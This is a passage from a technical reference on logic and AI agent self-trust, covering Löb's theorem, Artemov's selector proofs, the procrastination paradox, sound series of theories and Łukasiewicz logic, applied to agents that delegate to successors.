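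Löb's theorem fails for belief in these logics. The paper gives a small model in which an agent believes "if this agent believes p, then p" without believing p. If the theorem held, an agent that trusted its belief in this way would also believe p.

The paper doesn't test delegation, and it leaves open whether such agents would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. To delegate, the parent would have to believe "if an agent of this kind believes b → G, then b → G". The logic has no such axiom, and it can't have one for every sentence. The following argument for this is this reference's own. Let δ be the sentence "this agent does not believe δ".

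1. By self-trust, the agent believes "if this agent believes δ, then δ".
2. Since δ denies that the agent believes δ, the agent concludes that it does not believe δ. That conclusion is δ, so it believes δ.
3. The axioms alone led to this, so by necessitation the agent believes that it believes δ.
4. It now believes both that it believes δ and that it doesn't, which the logic forbids.

The paper's knowledge operator has a more serious problem. Whatever an agent knows is true, and by necessitation the agent knows every theorem. Let κ be the sentence "this agent does not know κ". If the agent knew κ, κ would be true and the agent would not know it. So the agent doesn't know κ. This proves κ, so by necessitation the agent knows κ, which is a contradiction. This argument, the knower paradox, doesn't use positive introspection, so dropping that axiom can't prevent it. The paper requires a logic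 for reflective agents to admit self-referential sentences, but its own logics become inconsistent when they do.

The belief operator is consistent without the knowledge operator. Kogure and Kurahashi report a version of Rosser provability whose general laws are exactly distribution, necessitation and the ban on believing a contradiction. Arithmetic supplies self-referential sentences in this setting, and they lead to no contradiction. An agent could safely have beliefs of this kind, but it would have no general reason to act on a successor's beliefs.

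### Consistency one case at a time

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, argues that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency, a case he first made in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019). The sentence Gödel showed to be unprovable is a single general statement, "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1". In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), Artemov instead treats consistency as a series of separate statements: 0 doesn't code such a proof, 1 doesn't, 2 doesn't, and so on.

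To prove a series, he requires a selector, which is a program that turns each number n into a proof of the nth statement, and a verifier, which is a single proof that the selector always succeeds. The selector for consistency works as follows:

1. Given a derivation, find how complex its most complex formula is.
2. Take a definition of truth for formulas up to that complexity. Peano arithmetic has one for each level, though it has none for all levels together.
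3. Prove, line by line, that every formula in the derivation is true by this definition.
4. Since 0 = 1 is not true by this definition, conclude that the derivation doesn't end in 0 = 1.

Peano arithmetic proves that this procedure always yields a correct proof. It still can't prove the general statement, because the definition of truth changes from case to case. The selector has to be an explicit program so that anyone can run it and check the result. If Peano arithmetic proved only that a proof of each case exists, one could conclude that there really are such proofs only by trusting that the existence statements it proves are true.

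The formal part is easier to obtain than this suggests. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) discusses a "gerrymandered" selector that tests whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If n doesn't, the selector writes out the computation that shows this, and if n does, the selector uses the contradiction to prove that n doesn't. Peano arithmetic can verify this selector too. Artemov excludes it because it doesn't come from a genuine argument for consistency, and notes that logicians exclude Rosser's version of consistency for a similar reason. That is a fair reply about what mathematicians should count as a consistency proof, but it is less useful to an agent, whose verifier checks only the formal part and would accept both selectors.

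*Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) finds infinitely many sound theories stronger than Peano arithmetic whose consistency Peano arithmetic can prove by this method. According to Artemov, Peano arithmetic cannot prove the consistency of the theory that adds Gödel's consistency statement to it by this method.

Artemov concludes that his result removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and artificial intelligence. This is right for an agent that has a particular proof p, because Peano arithmetic can prove "if p is a proof of b → G, then b → G" by checking p.

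Delegation needs this before p exists. When the parent decides whether to build the successor, D2 tells it only that there will be some proof, so it needs the general statement "for every p, if p is a proof of b → G, then b → G". A selector shows that each case of this statement is provable. To pass from there to the statement itself, the parent would have to trust its own proofs, which was the original problem. (This objection and the reply that follows are this reference's own.)

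The designer could respond by changing the licence, much as Weaver's box rule does, so that a verified series also permits an action. Let the nth statement be "if n is a record of the successor's run, then G". Given n, the selector checks whether n is such a record. If it isn't, the statement holds trivially. If it is, the record contains the action b and a proof of b → G, which the selector combines to prove G. The parent can verify that the selector works for every n before it builds anything. If the parent's system is sound, every statement in the series is true, including the one whose n records the actual run, so G holds.

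This succeeds when the parent accepts a series and the successor accepts only ordinary proofs, but the successor can't approve an agent like itself. If the successor could also accept a series, any general argument the parent used to approve it would give a verified series for each b, including "open the valve fully while the tank is at its pressure limit". The successor could submit that series to justify doing so, so a sound system can't contain such an argument.

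## Whether a licensed action reaches its goal

An agent that acts on proof relies on its system being right, but logicians often establish something weaker. The weakest property they show is that a system doesn't prove every sentence. Consistency means that it never proves both A and ¬A. These two properties are equivalent in classical logic but not in LP. Soundness, which is stronger than both, means that whatever the system proves about numbers is true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

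In general, only sound axioms guarantee that a licensed action reaches its goal. Suppose a controller's goal is for the tank to empty eventually. Its axioms are Peano arithmetic, some facts about drains, and the false sentence "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", which Weaver used as his example of a dangerous addition. The suggester proposes giving control of the drain to a computer that checks each number in turn and opens the drain if it finds one that codes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic. From the false axiom, the controller can prove that the computer will find such a number. It can therefore prove "if the computer controls the drain, the tank eventually empties", and the verifier accepts the proof. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the controller's axioms are consistent too, but no such number exists, so the drain never opens and the tank stays full.

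For each number n, the controller can also prove by a finite computation that n does not code such a proof. Its system is therefore ω-inconsistent. *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result* (2017) calls a theory ω-inconsistent if, for some property, it proves that 0 has it, that 1 has it, and so on, but also proves that not every number has it. In classical logic this needn't produce a contradiction, since a proof can use only finitely many of these results. Such a theory can still have nonstandard models, which satisfy all its axioms but contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. In a nonstandard model of the controller's theory, the computer succeeds at one of these extra numbers, which a clock counting up from 0 would never reach.

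How much the agent needs depends on its goal. The table assumes that the agent takes the action and that its system can reproduce finite checks:

| Property of the system | Licence for "the tank never bursts" | Licence for "the tank eventually empties" |
|---|---|---|
| does not prove everything | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| consistent | goal reached | no guarantee |
| sound | goal reached | goal reached |

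Consistency is enough for the first goal because a finite check would refute the licence if the tank burst.

### Leaving the button to the next agent

Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent that wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step, the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, an identical agent faces the same choice one step later. The agent does nothing if it can prove that someone will press the button anyway, and otherwise it presses. It reasons as follows:

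1. Suppose this agent does nothing. The next agent then either presses the button or does nothing.
2. If the next agent does nothing, it has a proof that a later agent will press.
3. That proof can be trusted, so a later agent will press.
4. Someone therefore presses the button in either case, and this agent may do nothing.

Every later agent finds the same argument, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

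An agent that reasons in ZFC cannot take the third step. It finds no proof, falls back on pressing the button, and reaches its goal at once. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as what prevents the paradox in ZFC, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. They report that two earlier proposals did bring it back, including a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that replaces proofs with probabilities.

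### Why an endless chain of trust is unsound

The paradox adds little in a classical system that asserts its own soundness, since such a system already proves everything. It matters more for a series of different theories. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an infinite series of consistent theories in which each theory proves that the next is sound and none asserts its own soundness. However, Fallenstein points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these theories are unsound.

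Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that explains why. If T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on all extend Peano arithmetic and each proves the next one sound, all of them have only nonstandard models.

The button example shows this briefly, in a reconstruction that is this reference's own. Let Sₙ be the sentence "some agent after agent n presses the button". Agent n reasons in Tₙ and presses the button unless Tₙ proves Sₙ.

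1. Tₙ proves that either agent n + 1 presses or Tₙ₊₁ proves Sₙ₊₁.
2. If agent n + 1 presses, Sₙ holds.
3. If Tₙ₊₁ proves Sₙ₊₁, then Sₙ₊₁ holds, because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound. So a still later agent presses, and Sₙ holds again.
4. Tₙ therefore proves Sₙ, and agent n does not press.
5. This is true of every n. Nobody presses, so every Sₙ is false.

So each theory has proved something false about the ordinary numbers. In every model of Tₙ, the agent that presses the button has a nonstandard number.

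The argument requires that the series of theories can be described in arithmetic. This is possible if a program can generate them, and an agent that has to write its successor's code needs such a program anyway. Real agents can't search through all proofs, but they could search up to a time limit and then press. The result is the same if each agent has time to find the short proof above.

### A series that is sound

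The proof uses trust only for Sₙ₊₁, the statement that something will happen eventually. In Fallenstein's own series, each theory proves only that the next is consistent, which avoids the problem. Tₙ is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". For any particular n, Peano arithmetic can check the condition, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

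Each theory refers to the next, without end, so it isn't obvious that any of them is consistent. Fallenstein derives this from the consistency of ZFC:

1. Reason in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction.
2. The extra axiom of Tₙ then has a false condition and adds nothing, so Tₙ is just Peano arithmetic. Tₙ₋₁ adds that Peano arithmetic is consistent, Tₙ₋₂ adds that Tₙ₋₁ is consistent, and so on up to T₀.
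3. ZFC can prove that every such finite tower is consistent. It has therefore proved "if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent".
4. Now suppose, outside ZFC, that T₀ really is inconsistent. ZFC can verify this, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC is then inconsistent.

If ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories are then also consistent, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and that it isn't. All the extra axioms are therefore true, so every theory in the series is sound.

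Each Tₙ can prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which is again enough to prove that any universal sentence provable in Tₙ₊₁ is true. This is enough for delegation when b → G is universal. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", if a finite computation can determine whether the world has survived up to a given time. The theories get weaker along the series, but from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength, because ordinals can't decrease forever.

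An agent in this series can't use the procrastination argument, because "a later agent presses the button" is not a universal sentence. If it found some other proof that a later agent would press the button, soundness would guarantee that a later agent did. In both cases someone presses it.

### Nonclassical logics and the button

The procrastination argument relies on weaker logical assumptions than the proof of Löb's theorem, so several logics that weaken or block that proof still allow the argument. This analysis is original to this reference and assumes that the agents have time limits.

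Unlike the delegation argument, this argument doesn't need contraction. Pressing the button is the goal, so each case uses its assumption only once. The argument can also split into cases, because whether a search finds a proof within a time limit is a bounded question, and even Ghosh's contraction-free arithmetic proves that every bounded sentence is true or false. Intuitionistic arithmetic proves this too. K3 also allows the argument, since statements about programs and buttons have no truth-value gaps there.

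In LP, the parent can derive Sₙ without the detachment that the third line seems to require, because LP's conditional is a disjunction. Trust in the next agent's proof of Sₙ₊₁ means "the next agent has no proof of Sₙ₊₁, or Sₙ₊₁ holds". If the parent describes pressing as having no proof, this is the same as "the next agent presses, or a later one does", which is Sₙ. In ST, a similar derivation works without cut if the designer states trust as a rule.

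The argument fails in Weaver's logic because the parent can conclude only that it is *assertible* that a later agent presses. But his endless chain relies on constants κ that no ordinary numbers satisfy.

### What a proof in PA⋆ guarantees

One commenter on the 2015 forum draft raised the procrastination paradox as a challenge to PA⋆, whose agent acts on any proof of a → G. The commenter asked whether provability in PA⋆ implies truth in ordinary arithmetic for some class of sentences, and whether the agent would do better than one that reasons in BAD, which is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "BAD is consistent". Because BAD proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent by Gödel's theorem, and so it proves a → G for every action a.

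The following answers are this reference's own and assume that PA⋆ has the self-trust the draft claims. The commenter mentioned universal sentences, the natural candidate, but doubted that they would work, and they don't. Because of its self-trust, PA⋆ proves the universal sentence γ, "γ is not provable". If g codes that proof, PA⋆ also proves "g does not code a proof of γ", which a finite computation shows to be false. Logicians usually classify arithmetical sentences by their quantifiers, and the lowest level contains those that a finite check can settle. This false sentence is at that level, so no level of the classification guarantees that what PA⋆ proves is true.

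Restricting G to statements about the tank works better. Suppose that some LP model makes everything PA⋆ proves at least true, and describes the tank correctly and without gluts. If the controller then takes action a after proving a → G, G comes about. Under this assumption, the PA⋆ controller won't find a licence to open the valve fully at the pressure limit if doing so would burst the tank. The BAD controller will find one, so PA⋆ is an improvement.

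The button doesn't belong to this safe subject matter, because whether an agent presses it depends on what PA⋆ proves. By the LP argument above, every PA⋆ agent can prove that a later agent will press it. "The next agent presses" may be a glut in PA⋆, in which case the theorem is at least true by PA⋆'s standards. But no agent actually presses the button, just as in a chain of BAD agents.

### Every step is safe, yet some step is not

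ω-inconsistency also arises in a logic with degrees of truth. In the infinite-valued logic of Jan Łukasiewicz, a sentence can have any value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The value of ¬A is 1 minus the value of A. A → B has value 1 if B is at least as true as A, and otherwise falls short of 1 by the difference. Detachment preserves full truth, but contraction fails. If A is half true and B is false, then A → (A → B) is fully true and A → B is only half true.

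This lets the Curry sentence have the value ½. Bacon (2011), in *Curry's paradox and ω-inconsistency*, explains that with only three values, a longer version, "if I am true, then if I am true, everything is true", makes every sentence provable. A similar problem arises for every larger finite number of values. With infinitely many values, a theory of arithmetic can consistently contain a truth predicate for which A and "A is true" are interchangeable. Bacon credits this result to Hájek, Paris and Shepherdson (2000), in *The liar paradox and fuzzy logic*.

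Restall (1995) showed in *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic* that such a theory is nevertheless ω-inconsistent. *Infinitesimally False* gives a simple version of the argument. It uses a strong form of "and" that adds up how far each part falls short of full truth, so if A is 0.9 true, two copies of A joined together are 0.8 true and ten copies are completely false. Let R be the sentence "for some n, Rₙ is false", where Rₙ is n copies of R joined in this way.

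- If R has the value 1, every Rₙ does too. None of them is false, so R has the value 0.
- If R falls short of 1 by any amount, enough copies bring Rₙ down to 0. So R has the value 1.

R therefore can't have any value if n ranges over the ordinary numbers. The formal theory proves R, and from it R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, but it also proves that some Rₙ is false.

Suppose an agent has a plan with infinitely many steps, where step n is to issue a certificate for Rₙ. (This application is this reference's own.) Call a step safe if its certificate is true. The agent can prove that each step it can name is safe, but it can also prove that some step is unsafe. If it seeks a licence for one step at a time, it will never find a reason to stop. The same is true if it accepts a verified series of proofs in place of a general statement. If it instead seeks a single licence for the whole plan, it will find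 a proof that the plan fails, but it will never be able to find out which step to change. These results can't all be fully true of the ordinary numbers, so the system the agent relies on is wrong somewhere.

Plans that don't involve truth avoid this problem. Restall also showed that Peano arithmetic in this logic, without the truth predicate, becomes ordinary classical Peano arithmetic. This helps a delegating agent with such plans, but it also means that Löb's theorem applies to statements about proofs, which belong to arithmetic, as it did in K3. Smith (2010), in *Curry's paradox, Łukasiewicz, and Field*, concludes from the work of Hájek, Paris and Shepherdson that Łukasiewicz logic cannot be a general solution to the paradoxes.

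Bacon traces the trouble to a rule about "some". The rule leads from "if A, then some number has property F" to "for some number, if A, then that number has F". He uses it to prove a sentence γ that says "for some n, assuming me n + 1 times leads to absurdity":

1. By definition, if γ holds, then for some n, n + 1 assumptions of γ lead to absurdity.
2. By the rule, for some n, if γ holds, then n + 1 assumptions of γ lead to absurdity.
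3. That makes n + 2 assumptions, so some number of assumptions leads to absurdity. This is γ.

The theory has now proved γ, so for any particular n, applying detachment n + 1 times to "n + 1 assumptions of γ lead to absurdity" would yield absurdity. Yet the theory also proves that the quoted sentence holds for some n. Bacon identifies two strong subsystems of Łukasiewicz logic that lack the rule, but doesn't show that either can have such a truth predicate along with the ordinary numbers. Some weaker logics without the rule, including Field's, are known to support a truth predicate.

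Other theories of truth are ω-inconsistent for different reasons. *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result* discusses Vann McGee's 1985 proof that a broad family of them is ω-inconsistent. McGee used a sentence that denies its own truth at some finite level, where the levels are "this is true", "it is true that this is true", and so on. Da Ré (2018), in *Inconsistency, Paraconsistency and ω-Inconsistency*, finds the same defect in theories of truth based on LP and on strict-tolerant logic, even though these theories have the ordinary numbers as a model, which an ω-inconsistent classical theory can't. In LP, a step can be both safe and unsafe, so "every step is safe" can be false without a number beyond the ordinary ones.

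*Infinitesimally False* proposes repairing Łukasiewicz's logic by adding truth values infinitely close to 1 and limiting "for all n" to numbers up to some infinitely large N. R can then have the value 1 − 1/(N + 1). The essay concedes that this arithmetic may have too few numbers, or that the result may be only a hierarchy in which each theory can express truth for the ones below it. Even if the repair works, Rₙ falls noticeably short of 1 only when n is infinitely large. An agent with an ordinary clock therefore never reaches the step where the failure occurs, just as it never reaches the step where the paradox put the button press.

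### Ruling out endless delay

The procrastinating agents argue as if by induction, but their argument has no base case. A designer can supply one by requiring a well-founded order of successors, in which no chain goes down forever. For example, each agent could carry a counter that its successor must lower, and an agent whose counter reaches zero must press the button itself. The designer doesn't have to fix the number of delays in advance, because the first agent could choose any finite number when it builds its successor. A deadline has a similar effect, and Fallenstein's sound series can handle it because a finite check can settle the sentence "Someone presses the button by midnight".

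A counter works well for tasks that end, such as pressing a button or emptying a tank. It works less well when the agents must keep a tank intact indefinitely, because it will run out while there is still work to do. But that goal is universal, so an endless chain can use the sound series instead. A goal that combines both kinds, such as "keep the tank intact forever and also find a cheaper way to do it", needs a counter only for the second part.

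Alternatively, the designer can penalize delay. Fallenstein and Soares give each time step a weight, with a finite total, so that distant rewards count for little. Suppose the weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and the reward is 1 at the step when someone presses the button and 0 at every other step. Pressing now earns ½. Waiting one step earns ¼, and the steps after the third can add at most ⅛, for a total of at most ⅜. Checking the first three steps therefore refutes the claim that waiting is at least as good. More generally, Fallenstein and Soares show that "this action is at least as good as the fallback" becomes a universal sentence if the weights and rewards are computable fractions. Each agent in a sound series can then trust its successor's proofs of such sentences.

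A designer who adopts weights like these only to make the proofs work changes the agent's goal, because everything that happens after some finite time then counts for almost nothing. An agent that values a flourishing civilisation would consider it almost as good for the civilisation to end at that time as to continue indefinitely, a judgement many people would reject.

A more dismissive reply is that nobody should expect correct answers in infinite problems, since many methods of reasoning break down there and no real machine will hand a task on forever. This is some reason not to treat the paradox as a practical forecast. But even in the infinite case, people can easily see that someone has to press the button, so the agent's reasoning has left out something they understand. A finite lifetime also doesn't help unless the agent's axioms include it. If a machine will break down after a billion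 steps but reasons as if time were endless, all billion agents can wait, and nobody will have pressed the button when the machine stops. Every agent, starting with the first, will have acted on a false theorem.

*Understanding Trust*, by Abram Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, defines trust without using proofs of soundness. An agent trusts a later version of itself if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify it. The paper studies agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means they maximise expected utility by asking which action they would have wanted to commit to in advance. Its main theorem says that such an agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, under five assumptions. The agent knows its own decision procedure. Its estimate of its later choice is at least as high as that choice's best attainable value, even though it may not know what the choice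 will be. It expects its separate choices to fit together. A self-modification changes only one response to one observation, and it is worth no more than if the agent had already been disposed to respond that way. The paper calls the assumption about later choices strong, and compares it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The agent must also be able to reason about its own probabilities, which the paper acknowledges has paradoxes of its own. The probabilities in the theorem are the agent's own beliefs, so an agent with inaccurate beliefs could be content with a successor that fails to reach the goal.
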